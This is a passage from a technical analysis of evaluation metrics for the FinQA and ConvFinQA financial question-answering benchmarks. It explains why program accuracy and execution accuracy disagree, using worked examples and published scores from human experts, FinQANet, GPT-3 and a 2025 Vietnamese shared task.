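These counts exaggerate how much exact matching would lower a real system's score. Apart from differences in how numbers are written, a one-step prediction can differ from an equivalent one-step gold program only if the operation is addition or multiplication, and most operations in FinQA are neither. A system trained on the dataset also picks up the annotators' habits, such as taking numbers in the order they appear on the page. A general-purpose language model that has seen only a few examples is less likely to follow those habits, so exact matching probably lowers its score more.

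For any set of predictions, and leaving aside oddities such as division by zero, the scores come in a fixed order:

$$\text{exact-match accuracy}\le\text{program accuracy}\le\text{execution accuracy}$$

If a paper uses exact matching but calls the result program accuracy, the gap it reports between execution accuracy and program accuracy will be at least as large as it would be under the official check. Some of that gap may come only from programs that add the same numbers as the reference program in a different order.

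It is often hard to tell which check a later paper used. The FinLLM Leaderboard may use "exactly matches" as shorthand for "is equivalent to", which is what the official evaluator checks. *Retrieval-Augmented Chain-of-Thought in Semi-structured Domains* defines program accuracy too loosely, as agreement between the two programs' results. The term therefore has at least three published definitions, and only the scoring code can establish which one produced a given number.

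Scores on FinQA's private test set are less open to doubt than scores on the public one. The FinQA team released the private questions without gold programs, so other researchers have to submit their predictions to the team's leaderboard for scoring. The public test set includes gold programs, so anyone can score their own predictions using whichever rule they like. If a team publishes its predicted programs, its choice of rule matters much less, because others can run the symbolic check on them afterwards.

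## Valid derivations that are rejected and faulty ones that are accepted

The symbolic check tests whether two formulas give the same result for every value their symbols could take. It treats constants as symbols too, so two valid calculations can fail if they are equivalent only because 1,000 times 1,000 is a million. A faulty calculation can pass if two table cells hold the same number. The verdicts in the following examples come from applying the reconstructed check by hand, so the released evaluator may give different verdicts for some of them.

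### Constants without values

FinQANet gave a wrong answer to the question about operating profit growing at the same pace (item K/2013, from a Kellogg report), which can be answered correctly in several ways. The gold program, `divide(2098, 2014), multiply(2098, #0)`, simplifies to $a^2/b$, or about 2,185.5, where $a$ is the 2013 profit and $b$ is the 2012 profit, both in millions of dollars.

Many people would work out the growth rate first:

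`subtract(2098, 2014), divide(#0, 2014), multiply(2098, #1), add(2098, #2)`

The growth rate is 84/2,014, or about 4.17%. Applied to 2,098, it gives an increase of about 87.5, and adding this to 2,098 gives 2,185.5 again. The unfolded expression is

$$a+a\cdot\frac{a-b}{b}=\frac{ab+a^2-ab}{b}=\frac{a^2}{b}$$

This program has twice as many steps as the gold program, but its only arguments are $a$ and $b$, so it should pass.

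Someone used to spreadsheets might add 1 to the growth rate and multiply once:

`subtract(2098, 2014), divide(#0, 2014), add(#1, const_1), multiply(2098, #2)`

This is the same mathematics and the same result. But the check gives `const_1` a symbol, say $c$, and the difference from the gold program is then

$$a\left(\frac{a-b}{b}+c\right)-\frac{a^2}{b}=ac-a=a(c-1)$$

The difference is zero only if $c=1$, and the check has discarded the fact that `const_1` is 1. The program fails the check whether the evaluator rejects extra arguments or gives them new symbols, but it counts as correct under execution accuracy.

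An evaluator could avoid this by leaving constants as numbers and using symbols only for figures from the report. *APOLLO* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) generates extra training programs by changing gold programs in ways that keep the result the same. These rewrites are convenient for testing the options. In the table, $x$ is the result of the original program and $k$ is a constant that the gold program doesn't contain.

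| Rewrite | Extra constant gets a new symbol | Extra constant causes rejection | Constants stay as numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the inputs of an addition or multiplication | pass | pass | pass |
| Add $k$, then subtract it | pass | fail | pass |
| Multiply by $k$, then divide by it | pass | fail | pass |
| Multiply or divide by `const_1` | fail | fail | pass |

Nobody would add a constant and then subtract it, but a program that multiplies by 1 is rejected for the same reason as the spreadsheet version of the Kellogg forecast. As Sun and colleagues point out, infinitely many programs calculate any given correct answer, so listing more reference programs can't completely solve the problem.

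Exact matching rejects every alternative in this section, including `multiply(#0, 2098)` in place of the last step of the Kellogg program. Cho and colleagues use it for all the program accuracy figures they report, comparing the first non-empty line of the model's reply with the gold program as text. Many of the programs rejected this way could be ones that the original definition accepts.

### Table operations and explicit sums

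Suppose that a question asks for the average share-based compensation cost over the three years in the ConvFinQA example, when it was 18.1, 14.6 and 13.8. An annotator could write `table-average(share-based compensation cost)`, and a system could write

`add(18.1, 14.6), add(#0, 13.8), divide(#1, const_3)`

Both programs give 15.5. The check represents the whole table operation as a single symbol $t$ and compares it with $(a+b+c)/k$. The two expressions have no symbols in common, so the system's program fails. It would also fail if the annotator had written the additions and the system had used the table operation.

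This is simple to fix. An evaluator already needs the table to execute `table-average`, so it could replace the operation with the numbers in the row before doing any algebra. If it also leaves constants as numbers, both programs become $(a+b+c)/3$.

The same fix doesn't work for `table-max` and `table-min`. If the question asks for the gap between the highest and lowest cost, the annotator might write

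`table-max(share-based compensation cost), table-min(share-based compensation cost), subtract(#0, #1)`

while a system writes `subtract(18.1, 13.8)`. Both give 4.3. Expanding the row turns the gold program into $\max(a,b,c)-\min(a,b,c)$, which equals $a-c$ only if the first figure is the highest and the last is the lowest. The system may well have looked along the row and picked the right two numbers, but that comparison isn't part of its program.

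### The same quantity elsewhere in the report

If a report prints a figure twice in the same form, the check treats the two as identical, so a system can take the figure from either place. Problems arise when the report gives two sets of figures for the same quantity.

One of the FinQANet failures that Chen and colleagues describe in full concerns American Water's 2014 report, which has a table of unrecognized tax benefits (tax savings that a company has claimed but may not be allowed to keep). The balance starts the year at 177,947. Increases add 53,818, decreases take away 36,528, and the balance ends the year at 195,237. The question asks for the net change in tax positions, and the gold program is

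`add(53818, -36528), add(#0, 157)`

The 157 is for interest and penalties, which the table leaves out. The result is 17,447. A system could instead compare the opening and closing balances:

`subtract(195237, 177947), add(#0, 157)`

The balances differ by 17,290, which equals the increases minus the decreases, so the final result is again 17,447. Both programs include the 157, although it is debatable whether a year-end amount belongs in a change over the year.

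Let $p$ and $q$ be the opening and closing balances, $u$ the increases and $d$ the decreases (as a negative number). The programs agree if $q-p=u+d$, which holds for any table of this kind because the closing balance is by definition $p+u+d$. The check does not include this equation, so it rejects the second program, although execution accuracy accepts it.

Algebra alone would not fix this, because an evaluator would also have to determine which rows of a table add up to which others, and tables lay out their totals in many ways. It could test whether the numbers add up, which would be fairly safe with five- and six-digit figures but less so with small ones.

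Even a single table cell can contain a number in two forms. FinQA's version of this table gives the decrease as `-36528 ( 36528 )` because the original report put negative numbers in brackets. A system that subtracts the second form uses the right cell correctly but is still marked wrong. An evaluator could prevent this by treating −36528 as the negative of the symbol for 36528.

### Unit conversions

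Sun and colleagues open with a unit conversion from FinQA. The question asks what percentage of total debt was long-term debt in 2017. The text gives total debt as $4.7 billion, and the table gives long-term debt as $3,794 million. They compare the gold program with an alternative:

- `multiply(4.7, const_1000), divide(3794, #0)`
- `divide(3794, 4.7), divide(#0, const_1000)`

Both programs give about 0.807. Sun and colleagues use them to show how training on a single reference program wrongly penalises a correct alternative, but the example doesn't show that program accuracy would reject it. With $a$ for 4.7, $b$ for 3,794 and $k$ for the constant, both programs reduce to $b/(ak)$, so they match under Chen and colleagues' definition. However, Sun and colleagues describe program accuracy as a comparison of operators and operands. If that means comparing them position by position, the programs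 don't match, because their first operators differ.

A conversion that uses other constants does fail the symbolic check. A system might convert both amounts to thousands of dollars before dividing:

`multiply(4.7, const_1000000), multiply(3794, const_1000), divide(#1, #0)`

With $m$ for the larger constant, this is $bk/(am)$, which equals the gold program's $b/(ak)$ exactly when $k^2=m$. Since 1,000 squared is 1,000,000, the conversion is correct, and the program would pass if constants stayed as numbers.

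Some systems do the conversion without writing it as a step in the program, as in `divide(3794, 4700)`. Leaving constants as numbers doesn't help here because the program has no constants, and 4700 appears neither in the gold program nor in the excerpt that Sun and colleagues print. FinQANet can't produce this program because it takes its numbers from the question, the retrieved parts of the report or the language's list of constants, but a general-purpose language model can write any number. An evaluator could test whether an unfamiliar number is a gold argument multiplied by a power of ten, although a report with enough round numbers would produce some false matches.

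Multiplying the final ratio by 100 changes the result, so the program fails on both program accuracy and execution accuracy. This doesn't affect the gap between them.

### Earlier answers in a ConvFinQA conversation

ConvFinQA adds a type of wrong rejection that can't occur in FinQA. The last question about share-based compensation asks for the change between two sums that the conversation has already produced, 11.8 and 9.4, but its gold program recomputes both from the report. The obvious alternative, `subtract(11.8, 9.4)`, also gives 2.4 and is arguably closer to the question, which refers to "the sum of those amounts". The check rejects this alternative because 11.8 and 9.4 don't appear in the gold program, so it compares $(a+b)-(c+d)$ with $e-f$.

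The rejection depends on how the dataset stores its programs. When Chen and colleagues planned the ConvFinQA conversations, they let a later turn refer to an earlier turn's result as `#0`. If the finished program had kept this notation, the gold program for the last question would be a single subtraction, and recomputing the sums would seem unusual.

FinQANet's input contains the earlier questions but not their answers, so it can't copy 11.8 from the conversation. A newer model that sees the earlier answers can copy the number instead of recalculating it, but program accuracy marks this as wrong. Comparing the two models on program accuracy therefore somewhat favours FinQANet, at least on questions that build on an earlier calculation.

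An evaluator could replace each reused answer with the program that produced it. Substituting $a+b$ for 11.8 and $c+d$ for 9.4 makes the two expressions identical. The evaluator would have to avoid replacing a matching number that appears in the report for an unrelated reason.

Rounding can make execution accuracy reject a valid derivation that reuses an earlier answer. Suppose the Kellogg forecast were a conversation, and the first turn gave the ratio of the two profits as 1.0417. Multiplying 2,098 by this rounded ratio gives 2,185.4866, while the full calculation gives about 2,185.5035. A comparison to several decimal places would reject the first result. Cho and colleagues round both results to the number of decimals in either the gold answer or the prediction, so they would accept it if the dataset recorded the answer as 2,185.5. Under the stricter comparison, a program check with substitution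 would accept a program that execution accuracy rejects, the reverse of the usual disagreement.

### Faulty derivations and equal numbers

Execution accuracy wrongly accepts a program when its mistake doesn't change the result. This happens most easily with yes/no questions. Suppose a question asks whether Kellogg's underlying operating profit rose in 2013. The right program is `greater(2098, 2014)`, where 2098 is the profit for 2013 and 2014 is the profit for 2012. The 2011 profit was 2,109, so a system that mistakenly compares 2011 with 2012 writes `greater(2109, 2014)` and also gets "yes". Program accuracy correctly rejects this program because 2109 isn't in the gold program.

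A tolerance can hide a mistake as well. A system might take "the same pace" in the forecast question to mean the same number of dollars, which gives $2a-b$, or 2,182. The gap between this and the gold result is

$$\frac{a^2}{b}-(2a-b)=\frac{(a-b)^2}{b}\approx 3.5$$

The results of the two readings differ by 0.16% of the gold result, so a scorer with a 1% tolerance would count them as the same answer. With exact comparison, the second reading fails on both program accuracy and execution accuracy.

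The question about non-vested shares is harder. FinQANet left out the price per share, which was 42 in both years. Chen and colleagues list its answer as an error, even though the 42 cancels if both occurrences have the same symbol.

Now give each table cell its own symbol, with $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the share counts in 2009 and 2010 and $p_1$ and $p_2$ for the prices. The difference between the gold program and the prediction is

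$$\frac{s_2p_2-s_1p_1}{s_1p_1}-\frac{s_2-s_1}{s_1}=\frac{s_2}{s_1}\left(\frac{p_2}{p_1}-1\right)$$

This is zero only if the price didn't change. Small changes in the 2010 price have a large effect on the correct answer and none on FinQANet's:

| Price in 2010 | Gold program | FinQANet's program |
|---|---|---|
| 42 (as reported) | −6.4% | −6.4% |
| 43 | −4.2% | −6.4% |
| 45 | +0.3% | −6.4% |

In another FinQA question, the price does change. It asks how the number of Garmin shares vested changed from 2005 to 2006, given the average fair value of options in each year. The gold program divides each year's total fair value by that year's average, giving about 870 for 2005 (8,249/9.48) and about 470 for 2006 (9,413/20.01), a fall of about 400. A system that ignored the averages would subtract the totals and report a rise of 1,164. Execution accuracy would detect this mistake, but not the same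 mistake in the question about non-vested shares.

FinQANet's program may not have been a mistake, though. *Weakly Supervised Semantic Parsing with Execution-based Spurious Program Filtering* (2023) describes spurious programs as right only by coincidence. An accountant who saw that the price was 42 in both years could reasonably leave it out, and the result would not be a coincidence, but a system that missed the price would write the same program. FinQANet probably missed it, since it did badly on questions that needed more than two steps, but its output can't confirm this.

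Program accuracy therefore accepts both the careless derivation and the deliberate one if equal numbers share a symbol, and rejects both if each cell has its own. Separate symbols are safer if the program is meant to be reused, because only the gold program would still work on a report with a different price.

Giving equal values the same symbol can also let faulty programs pass. Garmin's table lists the risk-free interest rate as 4% in both 2004 and 2005, and the expected life of options as 6.3 years throughout. Suppose a question asks for the change in the interest rate from 2004 to 2005. The gold program is `subtract(4, 4)`, which becomes $a-a$, or zero. A system that reads the wrong row writes `subtract(6.3, 6.3)`. If the evaluator gives 6.3 a new symbol, this becomes $c-c$, which is also zero, and the program passes. Rejecting programs with arguments that aren't in the gold program prevents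 this, but it also rejects correct programs in which an extra constant cancels out.

Leaving constants as numbers causes a similar problem when numbers repeat. Suppose that the question asks for the average expected life over all three years and the system leaves one out:

- `add(6.3, 6.3), add(#0, 6.3), divide(#1, const_3)`
- `add(6.3, 6.3), divide(#0, const_2)`

If the constants are replaced by symbols, the two programs become $3a/k$ and $2a/m$, and the check rightly rejects the second. If the constants stay as numbers, both programs simplify to $a$, and the faulty one passes. If each cell also has its own symbol, the programs become $(a_1+a_2+a_3)/3$ and $(a_1+a_2)/2$, which differ. An evaluator that treats constants as numbers should therefore also track which cell each number came from, but the current prediction format doesn't include that information.

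Both execution accuracy and program accuracy count some faulty derivations as correct. For example, a system might read the expected life for 2004 when the question is about 2005. Because the value is 6.3 in both years, its program still matches the gold program, and the error doesn't contribute to the difference between the two scores.

### Defects of the check and real differences

All these disagreements depend on how much of the report could change before the two programs gave different results. Execution accuracy compares the programs only on the report's printed values, while the symbolic check compares them over every value of every symbol, including impossible cases in which `const_1` is 7 or a closing balance doesn't match the changes during the year.

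For judging a disagreement, it makes more sense to let the report's figures vary but keep fixed whatever must hold in any report: the values of constants, the meaning of table operations, the relationships between totals and their parts, and the way earlier answers in a conversation came about. Let $R$ be the set of all reports that respect these facts. A prediction with function $f_p$ then uses the same calculation as a gold program with function $f_g$ if

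$$f_p(r)=f_g(r)\quad\text{for every } r\in R$$

This standard is an aid to reasoning, and the FinQA evaluator doesn't implement it. It sorts the main examples as follows:

| Prediction | Condition for agreeing with the gold program | Source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Kellogg forecast using `const_1` | `const_1` is 1 | defect of the check |
| Average written as explicit additions | the row contains those three figures | defect of the check |
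| Change in American Water's tax balance | the table adds up | defect of the check |
| Debt ratio calculated in thousands | 1,000 squared is 1,000,000 | defect of the check |
| Reused answers in ConvFinQA | the answers are the sums they stand for | defect of the check |
| Highest and lowest cost picked by eye | 2010 was the highest year and 2008 the lowest | real difference |
| Kellogg profit comparison for the wrong years | profit moved in opposite directions in 2012 and 2013 | real difference |
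| Non-vested shares without the price | the price didn't change | real difference |

In the first five rows, the condition always holds for that kind of report or conversation, so the check rejects a valid derivation. In the last three, the condition happens to hold for one company in one period. For the non-vested shares, the two scores disagree only if the evaluator gives each cell its own symbol or fails to cancel the 42.

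A real difference between programs isn't always a mistake by the system. A program that starts with 18.1 and 13.8 as the highest and lowest costs answers the question correctly, and one that leaves out an unchanged price may too. Part of the reasoning took place before the program began, so the program doesn't fully explain the answer. Rejecting these programs under program accuracy is fair if the aim is a calculation that an analyst can check and reuse, but too harsh if the aim is to find out whether the system understood this particular report.

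## What the gap between the scores shows in people and models

Worked examples show that program accuracy can reject good calculations and that execution accuracy can accept bad ones, but they don't show how often either happens. Published scores give some idea, because researchers have scored finance professionals, crowd workers and many systems on both metrics. The most useful comparisons are between groups that should differ in how often they reach the right answer through a wrong calculation, or in how closely they follow the annotators' habits in writing programs.

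### What the gap contains

The score gap has two parts. Let $R$ be the share of all questions with a valid derivation that program accuracy rejects, and $S$ the share with a spurious program that execution accuracy accepts. With $E$ for execution accuracy and $P$ for program accuracy,

$$E-P=R+S$$

A gap of 4 points could consist entirely of wrong rejections, entirely of lucky results, or of any mixture, and you can't tell which from the two scores alone.

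They can set limits, though. Let $V$ be the share of questions on which the system gives a valid derivation, which is what most readers want to know. Then

$$V=P+R=E-S,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P\le V\le E$$

The true rate lies between the two scores if two assumptions hold:

- Every program that matches the gold program is a valid derivation.
- Every valid derivation gives the gold result under the comparison rule in use.

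A wrong gold program breaks the assumption about matches, because a system that reproduces the annotator's mistake gets full credit. Percentages often break the assumption about results. If a system correctly answers 0.247 where the dataset has 24.7, its valid derivation counts towards neither score, so $V$ can be higher than $E$.

The gap in points can also mislead. A two-point gap is about 2% of the right results for a system that gets nearly every question right, but 10% for a system that gets a fifth of them right. The ratio $(E-P)/E$, the share of right results that came without a matching program, is therefore useful as well.

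### Finance professionals and crowd workers

To test the quality of FinQA, Chen and colleagues hired two more finance professionals, who wrote out their calculation steps for 200 randomly chosen questions, following the same procedure as the original annotators. One scored 92.25% on execution accuracy and 89.44% on program accuracy, and the other scored 90.06% and 85.53%. The team also gave the questions to non-expert workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A year later, the team ran a similar test on 200 ConvFinQA questions.

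| Group | Execution accuracy | Program accuracy | Gap (points) | Right results without a matching program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals, FinQA | 91.16% | 87.49% | 3.67 | 4.0% |
| Crowd workers, FinQA | 50.68% | 48.17% | 2.51 | 5.0% |
| Professionals, ConvFinQA | 89.44% | 86.34% | 3.10 | 3.5% |
| Crowd workers, ConvFinQA | 46.90% | 45.52% | 1.38 | 2.9% |

A professional who writes out a calculation and gets the gold result has probably reasoned correctly. Some may get it by luck, but that can't be common among people who answer nine in ten questions correctly. Most of the gap between the professionals' two scores is therefore likely to come from correct programs being marked wrong, which would mean that roughly 4% of correct expert work fails under program accuracy.

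The samples are small. With 200 questions, the FinQA gap would be only about seven questions per person. The number scored seems to have been lower, since 92.25% of 200 is 184.5, which is not a whole number of questions. The two scores of the professional who got 92.25% fit 131 right results and 127 matching programs out of 142 questions. That four-question gap is compatible with a true gap of about 1 to 7 percentage points.

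The two professionals agreed with each other on 92.65% of questions by execution accuracy and 86.76% by program accuracy. Chen and colleagues don't define agreement. If it means giving the same result for execution accuracy and equivalent programs for program accuracy, the two people reached the same result by different programs on about 6% of questions. That would be good evidence that a question can have more than one valid program, because the comparison doesn't involve the gold program. If agreement only means that both people got the same mark, the drop shows that one person's program often matched the annotator's when the other's didn't.

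Both professionals used the same ten operations and procedure as the annotators, which would have made them more likely to write similar programs. Someone working in a spreadsheet would probably match the annotators' programs less often, so 4% may be a low estimate for experts in general.

The crowd workers help to separate luck from wrong rejection because they made far more mistakes. Suppose that a fraction $u$ of valid derivations fail the program check, and that a fraction $c$ of invalid ones reach the gold result anyway. Under the same two assumptions as before,

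$$P=V(1-u),\qquad E=V+c(1-V)$$

One group's scores give two equations in three unknowns, $V$, $u$ and $c$. If professionals and crowd workers have the same $u$ and $c$, the two groups together give four equations in four unknowns. The FinQA scores then give $u\approx 3.9\%$ and $c\approx 1.1\%$. With these values, wrong rejection would account for about 3.6 points of the professionals' 3.67-point gap, and luck for about 0.1. For the crowd workers, wrong rejection would account for about 2.0 points and luck for about 0.5.

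The samples are too small for the decimals to mean much, and the two groups may well have different rates. The same calculation on the ConvFinQA scores gives a luck rate slightly below zero, which is impossible. But the main point holds even if the estimates are well off. Crowd workers got about half the questions wrong and still had a smaller gap than the professionals, which would be surprising if wrong programs often produced the right number.

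### FinQANet and the 2022 correction

The trained systems in this part date from 2021 and 2022, so their scores don't indicate what current models can do. The scores are still useful for studying the gap because these systems wrote programs in FinQA's own language and were scored with a check close to the original.

FinQANet first retrieves the sentences and table rows that seem relevant and then generates a program from them. Chen and colleagues originally reported 65.05% execution accuracy and 63.52% program accuracy for the best version, which used the language model RoBERTa-large. In May 2022 the FinQA team fixed a bug in the code that turned table rows into sentences for the retriever. The bug had leaked information about the correct rows, which made retrieval look better than it was. The corrected scores are 61.24% for execution accuracy and 58.86% for program accuracy, and the team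 said the other baselines dropped by a similar amount.

These percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,050 questions, although the published split has 1,147. With 1,050 questions, the gap was originally 16 questions and is 25 after the correction, which raises it from 2.3% to 3.9% of correct results. FinQANet's corrected share is nearly the same as the professionals' 4.0%, but the explanation could be quite different, because FinQANet wrote many more wrong programs that could have produced the right result by chance.

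Chen and colleagues also trained a weaker baseline, a plain sequence-to-sequence model, which scored 20.40% on execution accuracy and 18.29% on program accuracy before the correction. About a tenth of its correct results came from programs that didn't match the gold program. But only 2.6% of its non-matching programs gave the gold result, so luck was uncommon even if it explains all of those results.

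Applying the two-rate calculation to this model and FinQANet, using their scores from before the correction, gives $u\approx 1.1\%$ and $c\approx 2.3\%$. On these figures, slightly more than half of FinQANet's original gap was luck, while nearly all of the professionals' gap was wrong rejection. The figures also suggest that FinQANet departed from the annotators' way of writing a calculation less often than other professionals did. This is plausible because FinQANet was trained on the annotators' programs, but the calculation again assumes the same rates for two quite different systems.

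The breakdown by program type is based on fewer questions. The results by number of steps are from before the correction, and the breakdown includes results for questions with constants from both before and after it.

| Gold program | Execution accuracy | Program accuracy | Right results without a matching program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 70.27% | 68.77% | 2.1% |
| Two steps | 63.69% | 61.79% | 3.0% |
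| Three or more steps | 31.65% | 31.65% | 0% |
| With constants, before the correction | 39.80% | 39.80% | 0% |
| With constants, after the correction | 43.88% | 39.80% | 9.3% |

FinQANet's published gap of zero on programs with three or more steps was probably an accident of one training run. Longer programs usually allow more ways to reach the right answer, so a gap would be expected, but FinQANet got only about 25 of these questions right. When other researchers retrained it, it scored 28.57% on execution accuracy and 23.80% on program accuracy for the same group, which means that one in six correct results came from a program that didn't match the reference.

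After the correction, questions with constants have the widest gap in the breakdown, which fits the symbolic check's tendency to reject valid unit conversions. But the percentages are consistent with a group of 98 questions, so the 4.08-point gap would be only four questions. The gap was also zero before the correction, and the leak had nothing to do with constants. The result therefore adds little independent support to the algebra.

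### Later systems trained on FinQA

Zhang and Moshfeghi retrained FinQANet in *ELASTIC*, which describes a system that generates operations and their arguments in separate modules. They reported 68.96% execution accuracy and 65.21% program accuracy for their system, and compared these with FinQANet's scores from before the correction. The gap of 3.75 points is more than twice FinQANet's original gap.

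The overall gap of 3.75 points between execution and program accuracy doesn't agree with the paper's own breakdown by number of steps, where the gaps are 0.64 points for one step, zero for two steps and 0.68 for three or more. No weighted average of these can reach 3.75. With the dataset's usual mix of program lengths, the breakdown implies about 69.3% execution accuracy and 68.9% program accuracy. The implied execution accuracy fits the reported overall result, but the implied program accuracy is almost 4 points higher than the reported one.

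The supplement to *ELASTIC* contains another inconsistency. After the team added 30 training questions and 20 test questions, the system scored 64.5% and 63.8%, a gap of 0.7 points. Retraining could change both scores, but 20 extra test questions can't explain why the gap nearly disappeared. Until someone rescores the original outputs, ELASTIC's gap isn't good evidence either way.

*A Robustly Optimized Long Text to Math Models for Numerical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhang and Yu, 2022) describes the winning entry in the FinQA challenge, which combined three models by weighted voting. It scored 71.93% execution accuracy and 67.03% program accuracy on the private test set, a gap of 4.90 points, compared with 3.15 on the team's validation set. Each of the three models also had a wider gap on the private test set, by 0.75 to 1.57 points.

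The models were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the questions, the gold programs or the scoring. Zhang and colleagues had already found that FinQA's test examples differ from the rest. The classifier they trained to tell them apart scored 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A system that has learned the habits in its training data should match the gold programs less often on questions whose annotators worked a little differently. The private test could also contain more questions that can be solved in several valid ways. In either case, a system's gap can change with the test set.

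### Number-selection questions in ConvFinQA

On ConvFinQA, Chen and colleagues reported 68.90% execution accuracy and 68.24% program accuracy for FinQANet, a gap of 0.66 points. Number-selection questions, which need no calculation, lower the overall gap. On these, FinQANet scored 82.54% execution accuracy and 82.34% program accuracy, a gap of 0.20 points. On questions that need a program, it scored 62.14% and 61.26%, a gap of 0.88 points.

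The published ConvFinQA figures are consistent with 1,521 test questions, of which 504 are number-selection questions and 1,017 need a program. On these counts, the gap between the two scores amounts to ten questions, nine of which need a program. Leaving out the number-selection questions raises the gap from 0.66 to 0.88 points, as expected. That is still much smaller than FinQANet's 2.38-point gap on FinQA, so number-selection questions explain only a small part of the difference between the datasets.

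The way ConvFinQA was built probably explains more. Its conversations follow the steps of an existing gold program, so the earlier questions specify which quantities to calculate and in what order. Once a user has asked for the 2010 sum and then the 2009 sum, there are few valid ways to calculate the change between them.

The professionals' ConvFinQA gap was still 3.10 points. If the sample had the usual share of number-selection questions, and the two scores never differed on those, the gap on the remaining questions would be about 4.7 points. People seem to have departed from the prescribed steps more often than FinQANet did, although this again depends on fewer than ten questions per person.

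### GPT-3 and answers without programs

In the same study, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3 (text-davinci-002, from 2022). They gave it the correct supporting facts and ten worked examples, and repeated each test with three sets of examples. These scores are also out of date, but they were an early sign of how a system performs when it hasn't been trained on thousands of gold programs.

| What GPT-3 had to write | Execution accuracy | Program accuracy | Right results without a matching program |
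|---|---|---|---|
| Only the result | 24.09% | none | none |
| A program in FinQA's language | 40.81% | 36.62% | 10.3% |
| A program in ordinary notation, such as $a+b$ | 45.15% | 38.88% | 13.9% |
| An explanation followed by a program | 40.63% | 33.84% | 16.7% |

The gaps run from 4.2 to 6.8 points, compared with 0.66 for FinQANet on the same dataset. Execution accuracy varied between sets of examples, with a standard deviation of up to 4.7 points, so the order of the three program prompts isn't reliable, but the contrast with FinQANet is too large for this variation to matter.

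Number-selection questions narrow the overall gap more here. For ordinary notation, Chen and colleagues report that GPT-3 scored 48.85% on execution accuracy and 42.14% on program accuracy overall, a gap of 6.71 points. It scored 35.32% and 34.72% on number-selection questions, and 55.56% and 45.82% on questions that need a program, where the gap is 9.74 points.

After looking at samples of the output, Chen and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 often wrote the right number without writing a program, even though every example in the prompt derived the program first. FinQANet couldn't do this because its decoder forced it to produce valid program steps.

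This doesn't fit the split into wrong rejections and spurious programs. If GPT-3 writes 11.8 where the gold program adds 18.1 and −6.3, nobody can tell from the output whether it did the right sum. The gap needs a third term, $N$, for right results with no visible derivation:

$$E-P=R+S+N$$

Withholding program accuracy credit in these cases is right if the purpose is to check the calculation, but it isn't evidence that the reasoning was wrong. The result-only score of 24.09% shows that GPT-3 could often get the number unaided, although some of those correct answers would have been to number-selection questions.

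The two scores differed most in the second half of conversations built from two FinQA questions, where GPT-3 scored 22.85% on execution accuracy and 12.38% on program accuracy. Almost half of its correct results therefore had no matching program. Chen and colleagues don't separate these cases into missing programs, valid alternative calculations and errors that happened to give the right result, so the figure can't be used to estimate any one of them.

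### The VLSP 2025 shared task

The best recent evidence comes from a competition in Vietnam that required teams to submit programs and scored them on both program accuracy and execution accuracy, using the same hidden questions. The competition's dataset, ViNumQA, has 4,074 questions, of which 2,005 are translations from FinQA and 2,069 come from Vietnamese financial reports (Le, Ha and colleagues, 2025, *VLSP 2025 challenge*). Language models wrote the new questions and their programs, and human annotators reviewed them.

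*A Graph-Based Agent Approach to Numerical Reasoning Question Answering*, by Nguyen, Ha and colleagues, describes the entry by the team Innovation-LLM and gives a fuller leaderboard. One track limited models to 13 billion parameters and the other allowed larger ones. The scores in the table are from the smaller-model track unless marked otherwise.

| Team | Execution accuracy | Program accuracy | Gap (points) | Right results without a matching program |
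|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUSTUET | 79.88% | 76.63% | 3.25 | 4.1% |
| Vietnam Finance | 81.95% | 75.00% | 6.95 | 8.5% |
| Innovation-LLM | 79.14% | 69.82% | 9.32 | 11.8% |
| UIT_BlackCoffee | 74.26% | 69.67% | 4.59 | 6.2% |
| vietld | 68.49% | 61.83% | 6.66 | 9.7% |
| masterunited | 56.80% | 54.14% | 2.66 | 4.7% |
| Innovation-LLM, larger model | 84.00% | 74.07% | 9.93 | 11.8% |

HUSTUET and Innovation-LLM are unusually comparable because both used the Qwen3-8B model in the smaller-model track and their execution accuracy differed by less than a percentage point. HUSTUET trained its model on the competition's programs, while Innovation-LLM relied on prompts without any training. The gap between execution accuracy and program accuracy was about three times as wide for Innovation-LLM. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 676 questions, which would make the gap 63 questions for Innovation-LLM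 and 22 for HUSTUET, too large a difference to put down to chance.

The gap is much more likely to reflect a difference in style than Innovation-LLM's programs reaching the right answer by luck more often. Unlike a model given only instructions, a model trained on gold programs learns which of several valid forms the dataset usually uses. If so, a good part of HUSTUET's lead in program accuracy came from writing calculations in the expected form.

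Nguyen and colleagues give an example of a valid program that failed. A company earned 1,041 in the first quarter, which was 29.2% of its planned profit for the year, and the question asks for the full plan. The programs were:

- gold: `divide(1041, 0.292)`
- prediction: `divide(29.2, 100), divide(1041, #0)`

The predicted program and the gold program both give 3,565.07. (The paper prints the last argument as 0, which must be a misprint for `#0`.) The prediction fails on program accuracy because it uses 29.2 and 100, which aren't in the gold program.

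The team's prompt may have caused this mismatch. The team instructed the model to write a figure such as 48.8% as 48.8, so any calculation that needed 0.488 would require an extra division by 100. If the gold programs usually use the decimal form, this instruction could have caused many correct programs to be marked wrong. A different instruction might have raised program accuracy without improving the model's reasoning.

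Their tests of individual parts of the system also suggest that much of the gap comes from the form of the programs. The full system generates 15 programs for each question and submits the most common one. On the public test with the larger model, a version that generated only one program scored 79.48% for execution accuracy and 66.80% for program accuracy, while the full system scored 81.29% and 75.25%. Voting added less than 2 points of execution accuracy but more than 8 points of program accuracy, which cut the gap from 12.7 points to 6.0. The most common program is more likely to have the conventional form. Voting may also have removed some lucky errors, but about one in six right results would have had to be lucky to explain the whole original gap.

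The team had a stake in this interpretation, because the competition ranked entries by program accuracy. In the larger-model track, Innovation-LLM had the best execution accuracy but finished behind HUSTUET. In the smaller-model track, Vietnam Finance led on execution accuracy and HUSTUET led on program accuracy, so the choice of score decided the winner in both tracks. In a later journal version, Le, Ha and colleagues say one model led the smaller-model track on both scores, which conflicts with the results in their workshop paper.

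It is also unclear exactly how the programs were checked. Le and colleagues describe the original symbolic check, run with algebra software. Nguyen and colleagues describe sorting the inputs of additions and multiplications and comparing the programs as text, which would reject a sum that was grouped differently. This stricter check would widen every gap, but it wouldn't by itself explain the difference between teams, because the organisers scored them all on the same test.

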